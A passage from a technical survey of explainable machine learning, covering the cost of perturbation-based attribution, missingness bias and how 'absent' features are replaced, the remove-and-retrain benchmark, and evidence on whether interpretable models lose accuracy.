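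AttriBoT combines several shortcuts. The savings below follow from Liu and colleagues' formulas and assume 100 sentences of equal length, grouped into paragraphs of ten, with an 8-billion-parameter model replacing a 70-billion-parameter one. The evidence comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles.

| Shortcut | Saving | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
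| Reuse stored results for the text before the removed sentence | 2 times | The model reads from left to right | Exact, apart from rounding |
| Remove whole paragraphs first, then examine sentences in the top two | 7.7 times | A paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects | Correlation of 0.97 |
| Run the smaller model instead | 8.75 times | Both models respond alike to removals | High correlation between their attributions |
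| Let the smaller model discard half the sentences, then run the larger one on the rest | 2.8 times | The smaller model keeps the important sentences | It kept about 90 per cent of them |

Together, the shortcuts can make attribution more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues report that it can then take a thirtieth of the time the model takes to write its answer, which removes the usual objection that attribution requires too much computation.

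Liu and colleagues judge the shortcuts by how well they reproduce the results of removing each passage from the large model's input. Like occlusion, this removal can miss a fact that two sentences both state, so a shortcut that reproduced the results perfectly could miss it too. Results from the smaller model also apply to the larger one only to the extent that the two behave alike, which is hard to check without running the larger one.

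### Training a model to explain

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) does most of the computation in advance by training a second network to estimate Shapley values, using a loss based on the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP. Once trained, this network explains a new input in a single forward pass. The paper reports that it is accurate and orders of magnitude faster than methods that start afresh for each input.

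Training a second network to produce the explanations reduces the total number of model runs only if people need enough explanations. If training took 10 million runs of the original model and sampling took 2,000 runs per explanation, the second network would start to save runs after 5,000 explanations. If the original model changes, the second network may need retraining.

Cooper and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, that the explanations from any learned explainer are no longer grounded in the model they are supposed to explain. A learned explainer doesn't test a new input by removing parts of it, so it may be wrong about inputs unlike those it was trained on. It also gives the same answer every time, so repeating the explanation can't reveal the error, as it can with sampling. Checking some explanations against a long sampling run would show how large the errors are, at least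 for similar inputs.

### When the cost is still too high

Perturbation methods no longer take too much computation for a table of 20 features, a tree ensemble or a photograph divided into ten segments. They still do when a user wants reliable attributions for thousands of separate features of an arbitrary model. Finding interactions in long texts also takes a lot of computation. Even with ProxySPEX, 100 features would take about 2,000 runs if the tenfold reduction applies, and each run has to process the masked text again.

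Some perturbations require far more compute than a forward pass. Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to find which training images influenced a classifier's prediction. Removing a training image means retraining the classifier without it, so each run in that setting is a full training process.

The number of explanations matters as much as the time each one takes. A pathologist could wait 26 seconds for a RISE map of one biopsy. At the same speed, maps for a million photographs would take a graphics card about 300 days, while plain gradient maps would take about 17 hours.

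## Does removing a feature show what the model uses?

Running the model more times makes a perturbation explanation more precise, but it cannot correct an error that all the runs share. A method that greys out part of a photograph measures how the model responds to a photograph with a grey patch, which is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because the patch hides evidence the model was using, or because the patch itself looks like evidence for something else. Critics of perturbation methods object that the fall mixes these two causes, so it doesn't faithfully measure the feature's role.

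In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave the wrong class whichever patches they hid, with answers including "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". A picture dotted with black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. LIME would measure only the fall in the "flatworm" score, and so would treat the hidden patches as evidence for that class.

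*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a network correctly found a tumour. Blacking out other parts of the scan changed the network's answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.7 per cent of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones. Networks of the same design trained on damaged photographs classified 63.5 per cent of damaged photographs correctly. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise their subjects,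 and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

### What should "absent" mean?

One way to avoid strange inputs is to fill the gap with something plausible, but this changes what the explanation measures. Marginal replacement draws the missing features from the data without regard to the features that remain. Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the remaining features. If $x_S$ stands for the features present and $X$ for a random case from the data, the output for a subset $S$ is

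$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \quad\text{(marginal)}, \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \quad\text{(conditional)},$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent.

Suppose two smoke detectors always give the same reading, which is 0 in half of the data and 1 in the other half. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it never reads detector 2. For the input $(1,1)$, the outputs are:

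| Detectors present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ when only detector 2 is present. Marginal replacement sets detector 1 to 0 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. Conditional replacement uses only cases in which detector 2 reads 1. Detector 1 also reads 1 in those cases, so the average output is 1. The Shapley values are $(0.5, 0)$ under marginal replacement and $(0.25, 0.25)$ under conditional replacement, which gives half the credit to detector 2 even though the model ignores it.

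In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that marginal replacement is right because dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, not an observation about the world. This contradicts the theory behind the SHAP software, which calls for conditional replacement. They add that their criticism doesn't apply to the parts of SHAP that use marginal averages to approximate conditional ones, and that attempts to "improve" this approximation are mistaken.

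*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the case for conditional replacement, which can credit a feature the model never reads. Some researchers consider this an advantage because they want an explanation to reveal indirect influence. Both the conditional and marginal answers are useful in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest. Someone studying how its scores relate to race may want race to receive credit if age and criminal history carry information about it, while someone asking whether the formula takes race as an input needs the marginal answer.

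Marginal replacement has a weakness of its own, which is that it relies on inputs that never occur. In the example it runs the model on $(0, 1)$, although the detectors always agree. This does no harm when the model is $x_1$, but consider

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 4x_2(1 - x_1).$$

Whenever the readings agree, $g$ equals $x_1$, so no test on real data could tell the two models apart. But $g$ returns 4 at $(0,1)$, an input that never occurs in real data. This changes the Shapley values under marginal replacement to $-0.5$ and $1$, which reverses the ranking of the detectors. A model can therefore be made to behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, and explanations based on the artificial inputs will misdescribe its behaviour on real ones.

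Conditional replacement gives $g$ the same $(0.25, 0.25)$ as before. It also gives these values to the model $x_2$, because it depends only on outputs for inputs that occur. Strange behaviour on other inputs therefore can't affect it, but it can't show which of two perfectly correlated features a model uses. It does even worse when a method removes one feature at a time. If a model uses only detector 1 and that detector is removed, its reading can still be inferred from detector 2, so the output stays at 1 and detector 1 gets an attribution of zero.

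In photographs, a generative model can approximate conditional replacement by filling in the removed region. If the user removes a car's wheel, the generative model will probably paint another, and the score for "car" may hardly change even if the classifier relies on wheels. The result also depends on how well the generative model has learned the real distribution of photographs, which is unknown. Sridhar and colleagues point out that such replacements can introduce artefacts of their own.

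### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy. They keep the crude replacement but train a new network on images that have undergone it. Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", judges attribution methods and doesn't itself produce explanations. It has four steps:

1. Train a network and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
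2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say 30 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the method has found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with a random ranking and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the model. They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food 101 (pictures of dishes). They also ran a companion test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. Across both tests, they created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks.

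The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after they removed 90 per cent of the pixels. Lower is better for the attribution method.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Sobel filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
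| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random on every dataset once at least 30 per cent of the pixels were removed, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than random at 10 per cent. Ordinary SmoothGrad also failed to beat random. On Birdsnap, removing the 90 per cent of pixels it ranked highest left accuracy at 65.0 per cent, almost as high as with intact photographs. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The table shows both applied to plain gradients.

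The poor results are partly due to the researchers ranking pixels by signed attribution, which put pixels with large negative values last and so left them in the image. Gradient maps usually show absolute values, which rank pixels in the same order as squared values. When Hooker and colleagues squared the three basic attributions, all three did slightly better than random. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against signed rankings than against gradient maps as people usually draw them, though doing only slightly better than random is still a weak result.

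### What a good score rewards

The large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may depend partly on the shape of the regions they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered across the image. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that a network can lose many scattered ones and still perform well.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested how the shape of the removed region affects accuracy, using two rankings that ignore the model. On photographs of 200 bird species, the retrained network reached 71 per cent accuracy after they removed half of the pixels at random, but only 28 per cent after they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. Scattered random pixels are therefore too easy a baseline for any method that removes pixels in clumps, and random blocks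 would be fairer.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real attribution methods before ranking the pixels. The blurring used neither the model nor the image, so it could not add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across nine kinds of map, three datasets and three amounts of removal. Many of the improvements were small, and GradCAM, whose maps are already smooth, gave no clear result. Blurring also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a variant of the test designed to correct some of ROAR's faults.

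*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. GradCAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing the maps from the paper's method closed the gap. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation again did poorly, since accuracy didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone.

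Filling the gaps with one fixed value also lets the new network detect where the gaps are. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that several studies have identified this problem. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the network may learn to recognise species from the outline.

### A retrained model is a different model

Even with these faults corrected, ROAR would measure the accuracy of new networks, not the behaviour of the network that produced the explanations. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR shows how well a method finds a dataset's key features more than how well it explains a particular model. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their formal comparison of faithfulness measures because it changes the model as well as the input.

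In the example with two matching detectors, a correct explanation of the model $x_1$ names detector 1. If ROAR removes detector 1 and retrains, the new model uses detector 2 and is just as accurate. An explanation that wrongly names detector 2 gets the same score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, which is why they test several amounts of removal. Testing several amounts helps to detect redundancy, but it doesn't show which copy the original model used.

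They defend retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features, of which only four contain signal about the label. All 16 share a source of noise. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 features without signal first. When the researchers removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features were gone, which showed that the ranking was bad.

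The example also supports the critics. The 12 features don't predict the label by themselves, but they reveal the shared noise, so a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the other four. Removing them takes away information the first model uses, but the retrained model learns to predict without them. Retraining therefore correctly identifies which features contain signal but misidentifies which ones the first model relied on.

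Hooker and colleagues reply that the test is still informative when accuracy falls, because the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is plausible for networks of the same design trained on the same kind of images. A low score for an explanation is much harder to interpret, because the original network may have relied on pixels that a new network can replace with others.

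### Missing patches in image networks

Jain and colleagues looked for a way to remove part of an image without replacing the model. A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so any removed pixels need replacement values. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token that includes its position. Later layers can process any set of tokens, so a user can leave out the tokens for the removed patches.

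Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, ViT-S, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and dropped tokens for ViT-S. As more patches were missing, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least prominent patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions had little to do with the original class. They call such distortions missingness bias. ViT-S often kept its prediction, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

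Jain and colleagues found the same problem in three convolutional networks besides ResNet-50, in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and with several fill colours besides black. Blurring patches reduced the problem, but blurring doesn't fully remove the patches.

They then examined the effect on LIME. For ResNet-50, they computed explanations with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for each pair of colours. The explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. ViT-S's explanations were perfectly consistent, but this is weak evidence because patches were removed by dropping tokens, which involves no fill colour.

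Jain and colleagues ran a more convincing test. For each network, they removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. They repeated this with LIME rankings from a separately trained network of the same kind, LIME rankings from the other kind of network, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate, so removing patches couldn't distinguish a network's own explanation from a random one. On ViT-S, the network's own ranking changed its predictions fastest, followed by the ranking from the separately trained network of the same kind.

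Finally, they trained both kinds of network with half of the patches missing at random. ResNet-50 now kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed, and its own LIME explanation did better than the other three. ViT-S behaved much as it had before, which is the best evidence that dropping tokens was already a reasonable way to remove patches from its input.

### Training a model to expect gaps

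Training with masked inputs makes removal meaningful because the model learns what a gap stands for. Suppose each training example loses a random set of features, chosen without regard to its content, and a mask marks the gaps. If only the features in $S$ remain, the prediction that minimises the usual classification loss is

$$f(x_S) = P(y = 1 \mid x_S),$$

the probability of the label given what is still visible. A well-trained model comes close to this. The fall in output when a feature disappears then estimates how much the feature adds to what the others already reveal about the label.

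The mask should differ from anything that can occur in ordinary input. Brain scans have black backgrounds, so a network that receives black patches as masks can't always tell a masked region from empty background. A reserved symbol avoids this confusion. The language model of Madsen and colleagues learns during training that such a symbol marks a position with no information.

But masked training also changes the model. With the matching detectors, the new model has to make predictions when detector 1 is missing, so it learns to use detector 2. Its outputs for the four subsets match the conditional column of the table, and each detector receives 0.25. This explanation is correct for the new model, which can use either detector, but it would be false for the original model, which uses only detector 1.

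If the organisation deploys the new model, this does not matter, since the explanation describes the model in use. If it keeps the old one, the new model's explanations apply to the old one only to the extent that the two behave alike. Retraining also takes computation and access to the model. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics cards to train a ResNet-50, and a customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't retrain it at all.

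Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper change. Their method, MCal, leaves the network as it is and applies a linear correction to its class scores $z$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

They choose the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the network's original prediction for the intact input. To measure bias, they compare how often the network predicts each class with and without masks:

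$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of intact inputs assigned to class $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of masked ones. If a network calls half of the intact scans "healthy" but 90 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. If the shares stay the same, it is zero.

On medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining, although retraining did best on the brain scans. The corrected networks were also more accurate on masked inputs, and LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan model scored better on sufficiency. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial distortion of the outputs rather than a fault deep inside the network.

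The bias measure can't establish this alone, because it compares only totals. A network that guessed at random in the original proportions would score zero. A shift can also be appropriate, since masks that hide tumours should make more scans look healthy. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the networks still had usable information despite their skewed outputs. As with retraining, the explanations describe the corrected model, so that is the model the user should deploy.

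Built-in support for missing values doesn't guarantee a valid removal. XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees, has its own rule for missing entries, but Sridhar and colleagues found that using this rule increased the bias on two medical datasets. A likely reason is that a tree can learn where to send incomplete cases only if the training data includes some.

### Checking a removal

If changing only one feature changes a model's output, the model uses that feature, even if the resulting input is unrealistic. Showing how much the feature matters for ordinary inputs requires more evidence.

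A simple check is to remove something that should not matter, such as a patch of healthy tissue far from a tumour. If the diagnosis changes, either the model relies on that tissue or it is reacting to the gap. Filling the gap with different colours, or with healthy tissue from another scan, helps to tell which. An effect that appears with only one filling probably comes from the filling. Agreement between fillings is weaker evidence that the model relies on the tissue, because black, grey and white squares may all disturb the model in the same way.

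A stronger check, used by Jain and colleagues, is to train a copy of the model with masked inputs and compare how the two models respond to the same masks. If they respond alike, the original probably wasn't reacting to the unfamiliarity of masked inputs. If they differ, the reason may be missingness bias or new behavior that the copy learned, as with the matching detectors.

Real cases of absence are better still. A researcher can photograph a dog with and without its owner, then compare the change in the model's output with the change after masking the owner. If the two changes agree over many pairs, masking is a good substitute for real absence, at least for that kind of object and that model. Jain and colleagues also mention work that alters a dataset so that a model can reach high accuracy only by using known features. If a model reaches that accuracy, a valid removal method should lower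 its output sharply when it removes those features and hardly at all when it removes others.

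## Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

Someone who can read a model's computation can see which features it uses without having to remove any. Many people believe that readable models are less accurate as a result, but this belief combines three claims. The first is that a restricted class of models can represent fewer functions, which can be proved or disproved mathematically. The second is that the restricted class fits a given task worse, which only data can show, because the task may not need any of the excluded functions. The third is that readable models are harder to train, so a user may fail to find a good one even when the class contains it.

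### What the restrictions exclude

For a purely additive model, $g(x_1, x_2) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$, all the terms cancel in

$$g(0,0) - g(1,0) - g(0,1) + g(1,1) = 0,$$

whatever the two curves look like. For the alarm $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the same combination is $-1$, so no additive model can match all four outputs. The model's four errors, taken with these signs, must add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each has size 0.25. Exclusive-or, an alarm that sounds when exactly one detector responds, gives $-2$, so each error has size 0.5.

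| Input | Alarm | Best additive fit | Exclusive-or | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

The alarm's outputs have a mean of 0.75, and their squared deviations from it sum to 0.75. The additive fit leaves a squared error of 0.25, so LIME's equal-weight fit explained only two-thirds of the variance. For exclusive-or, the best additive fit explains none of the variance.

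These errors don't always reduce accuracy. If the model only has to decide whether the alarm sounds, a threshold of 0.5 turns the first fit into a perfect classifier. No threshold does this for exclusive-or. An additive model's outputs at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have the same sum as its outputs at the other two inputs, so they can't both lie below a threshold that the other two exceed. An additive classifier therefore gets at most three of the four cases right.

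A pairwise term solves exclusive-or, which equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. But the problem returns with more features. Parity asks whether an odd number of $k$ yes-or-no features are 1. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the number is odd and $-1$ if it is even, and suppose that every term of a model $g$ ignores at least one feature. Flipping a feature that a term ignores reverses $s$ but leaves the term unchanged, so the products of $s$ and that term cancel in pairs over all inputs. Therefore

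$$\sum_x s(x)\,g(x) = 0.$$

If $g$ had the right sign everywhere, every product in this sum would be positive, which is impossible. So a model with pairwise terms can't represent the parity of three detectors, however flexible its curves are.

A decision tree that tests one feature at a time needs $2^k$ leaves to represent the parity of $k$ binary features, or 1,024 leaves for ten features. If a path left a feature untested, flipping that feature would change the correct answer but lead to the same leaf, so every path must test all $k$ features. A neural network needs only ten hidden units for ten features. Unit $j$ switches on when at least $j$ features are 1, and adding the units' outputs with alternating signs gives 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. The rule "count the ones and check whether the total is odd" is easy to understand, but sums of small terms and short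 trees are the wrong formats for it.

A concept bottleneck excludes functions in a different way. If two inputs have the same concept values $c$, the model must give them the same prediction. With yes-or-no concepts, its accuracy is therefore at most

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\max_y P(y \mid c),$$

which is what it would achieve by choosing the commonest class for each combination of concepts. Suppose a model has to distinguish four equally common bird species using only "yellow belly" and "black crown".

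| Species | Yellow belly | Black crown |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 |

Species B and D have the same concept values, so the model can get only one of them right and its accuracy can't exceed 75 per cent. Adding a concept that separates B from D would raise this limit, but a better final layer wouldn't.

B-cos networks, which scale each unit's weights by how well they align with the input, have a milder limit. Doubling the input leaves the angle between the input and each unit's weights unchanged and doubles every unit's output, so the network's output doubles too. The alarm gives 1 at both $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1,1)$, so a B-cos network that receives only the two readings can't compute it. Adding a constant input removes this limit. Even without one, dimming a photograph evenly doesn't change which class scores highest, and few users would count that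 as a loss.

### The case that a simple model is usually there

A larger class always contains a model that fits the training data at least as well, but the advantage may be tiny. Semenova, Rudin and Parr develop this argument in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019). They study the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class $\mathcal F$ whose training loss is close to the lowest in the class:

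$$\hat R(\mathcal F, \theta) = \{f \in \mathcal F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\}.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the average training loss, $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest loss, and $\theta$ is the extra loss the user will tolerate. The Rashomon set is named after a Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to the set. If many different models do nearly equally well, at least one of them may be interpretable.

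There are 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four inputs of the two-detector alarm. If the user tolerates one error, the Rashomon set contains five of them: the alarm itself, exclusive-or, "always on", "copy detector 1" and "copy detector 2". The last three are simpler than the alarm. The Rashomon set for exclusive-or also has five members, but all five depend on both detectors. The ratio is 5/16 in both cases, so a high ratio alone doesn't guarantee a simple model.

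Semenova and colleagues therefore add conditions. They consider a simple class inside a complex one, such as scoring systems with a few whole-number coefficients inside the class of all linear models. Their theorem guarantees several simple models in the complex class's Rashomon set if:

- every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance $\delta$ of it;
- the loss is Lipschitz, which means that moving a model by a distance $\delta$ changes its loss on any example by at most $K\delta$ for some fixed $K$;
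- the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several models more than $2\delta$ apart.

Much of the argument depends on the first condition. If a simple model lies within $\delta$ of the best complex model, its loss is at most $K\delta$ higher, so it belongs to the Rashomon set whenever $K\delta \le \theta$. A larger set then contains more simple models to choose from. Exclusive-or fails the first condition when $\delta$ is small, because no constant or single-detector rule comes close to it. The Lipschitz condition excludes a count of errors for a model that compares a score with a threshold, since a tiny change in the score can make a right answer wrong.

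Another of their theorems assumes only that the true Rashomon set, defined by performance on the whole population, contains a simple model. With high probability, the best simple model's training loss is then higher than the lowest true loss in the complex class by no more than

$$\gamma + b\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(2n)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the tolerance, $b$ is the largest possible loss on one example, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of failure. With 10,000 examples, a tolerance of one percentage point and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the best simple model's training error is at most 2.2 points above the complex class's lowest true error. This theorem does cover plain error counts. But nobody can check its assumption, because it concerns the whole population. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that most of the conditions in their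 other results are also hard to verify in practice.

They suggest an indirect test. In their experiments, different standard learning methods tended to perform about equally well when the Rashomon set was large. A user can therefore run several such methods first and treat similar results as a sign that an interpretable model is worth searching for. The methods need to be of different kinds, because five deep networks performing equally well on photographs is little evidence that a short rule list would do so too.

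They also trained models from increasingly complex classes, such as deeper and deeper decision trees, on 52 datasets from a public repository. In all 52, the error at first fell as the class grew, while the Rashomon ratio rose or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the ratio began to fall. Past that point, extra complexity mostly added poor models. This supports choosing the smallest class at which the error levels off, though its models may still be too complex to read.

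Noise may explain why simple models do well in areas such as criminal justice, healthcare and lending. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios because of the way practitioners train models. Noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. Suppose 40 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, and a simple rule disagrees with the true rule on 5 per cent of cases. On those cases, the simple rule matches the label 40 per cent of the time and the true rule 60 per cent, so the simple rule's measured accuracy is only one percentage point lower overall.

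A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for readers of interpretable models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models can predict about equally well while their plotted curves look very different. For example, if two detectors always agree, one model may give all the weight to the first and another may give it all to the second. Each plot is faithful to its model, but the data don't favour either. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, reviews several ways the data or the predictions fail to determine the curves, and argues for restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

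### Accuracy on tables

Evidence that simple models compete well on tabular data is fairly old. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand from more than 15 years earlier that found simple models often reached over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones.

More recent comparisons use additive models that can learn complicated curves. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven types of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned both groups extensively, with 68,500 model runs in total, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This refutes the claim that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but it doesn't show that an additive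 model will match the best black box on every tabular dataset.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) covers far more tasks. It reviews 143 papers that compared both kinds of model on the same data, 430 datasets in all, and finds no consistent winner on the most frequently reported measures. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, though this advantage narrowed over time. Additive models remained competitive, especially on smaller datasets. This pattern makes sense because estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a single curve, so a flexible model may learn interactions that aren't real from a small dataset.

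The review doesn't compare additive models with the strongest black-box models for tabular data. Its neural networks were mostly multilayer perceptrons, the plain fully connected kind. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that ensembles of boosted decision trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, so matching a network isn't enough to show that a readable model loses no accuracy. When a paper reported several results for one kind of model, Doohan and colleagues recorded only the best, which favours whichever kind the original researchers had tried in more versions.

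*Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2024) reports that interpretable models scored 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points below state-of-the-art black boxes on the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. At the largest gap, the interpretable model ranks about nine more in every thousand such pairs of patients the wrong way round. The result held even for models that used only 2.2 per cent of the patient features. A hospital might accept this loss for a model that doctors can check, but the figure doesn't show how many treatment decisions would change.

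*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It didn't include black boxes, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost overall by requiring a model to be interpretable, but it does show when restricting an interpretable model further makes it less accurate. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, Explainable Boosting Machines (additive models with curves learned by small trees) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best overall, while linear models did worst. On the 79 datasets with two classes, Explainable Boosting Machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank clearly.

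The two-detector alarm suggests one reason for the difference. An additive model can't reproduce the alarm's outputs, but it can put all four on the right side of a threshold. Any error in the fitted function makes a numerical prediction less accurate, but it changes a classification only if it moves the output across the threshold.

Restrictions can also reduce accuracy more as the dataset grows. In the same study, symbolic regression did very well on small datasets, but its relative performance fell on larger ones, where its formulas stayed very short. More training time didn't seem to be the main remedy. Billa and colleagues suspect that the strict preference for short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns.

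### When the search fails

A restricted class can contain a perfect model that the training algorithm misses. For example, a tree with four leaves represents exclusive-or exactly, but ordinary tree-building algorithms choose one split at a time. Splitting on either detector leaves each branch with one input whose answer is 0 and one whose answer is 1, so no first split improves on guessing. An algorithm that stops when no split gives an immediate improvement returns a single leaf and gets half the cases right.

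Algorithms that search more thoroughly take longer. Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly look for sparse models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". One of these methods, Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, searches for a provably optimal small tree. Its trees were much smaller than the ordinary algorithm's but predicted slightly less well.

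Researchers can also underestimate interpretable models by tuning them too little, or overestimate them by comparing a carefully tuned new model with a poorly tuned alternative. Billa and colleagues warn that studies introducing a new method can unintentionally favour it. A benchmark that introduces no new method is therefore more trustworthy.

### Images and the concepts that leak

The interpretable designs for images begin with a neural network, whose flexibility can undo the restriction on the final step.

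A prototype network scores a species by comparing patches of the image with stored patches. But its convolutional layers could first identify the species as an ordinary classifier would, then write a code for that species into the vector at every position. One stored code per species would then be enough to reproduce the ordinary classifier's predictions exactly. This extreme case requires every vector to receive information from the whole image, but it shows that a prototype network can match a black box without comparing heads or wings in any way a person would recognise.

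Concept bottlenecks can avoid the limit on accuracy in a similar way if the concept values can be fractions. Most networks produce such soft scores instead of a firm yes or no. In the example of the four species, B and D both have a yellow belly and no black crown, which limited accuracy to 75 per cent. Suppose the network gives "yellow belly" a score of 0.9 for species B and 0.8 for species D. Both scores correctly count as "yes", but the final layer can use the gap of 0.1 to distinguish the species, which raises accuracy to 100 per cent even though the gap has nothing to do with the belly.

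This is concept leakage, where the concept scores carry information that their names don't describe. It also undermines corrections by the user. Suppose an expert looks at a bird of species D and corrects its belly score from 0.8 to 1. If the final layer chooses the species whose usual scores are closest, its prediction changes from D, which was correct, to B.

Designers have other ways to recover accuracy. Some represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for leakage. Others add a separate channel of unnamed features, so the score for a class becomes

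$$b + \sum_k w_k c_k + r(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is the part that the named concepts don't explain. This is more open about the missing information than a soft score, because a user can see how large $r(x)$ is. But if nothing limits this channel, it can reproduce the black box by itself and make the concepts unnecessary. Training the two parts to be uncorrelated isn't a complete safeguard. If a concept score is $-1$, 0 or 1 equally often, its square is uncorrelated with it, yet the score determines the square completely.

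### Adding concepts after training

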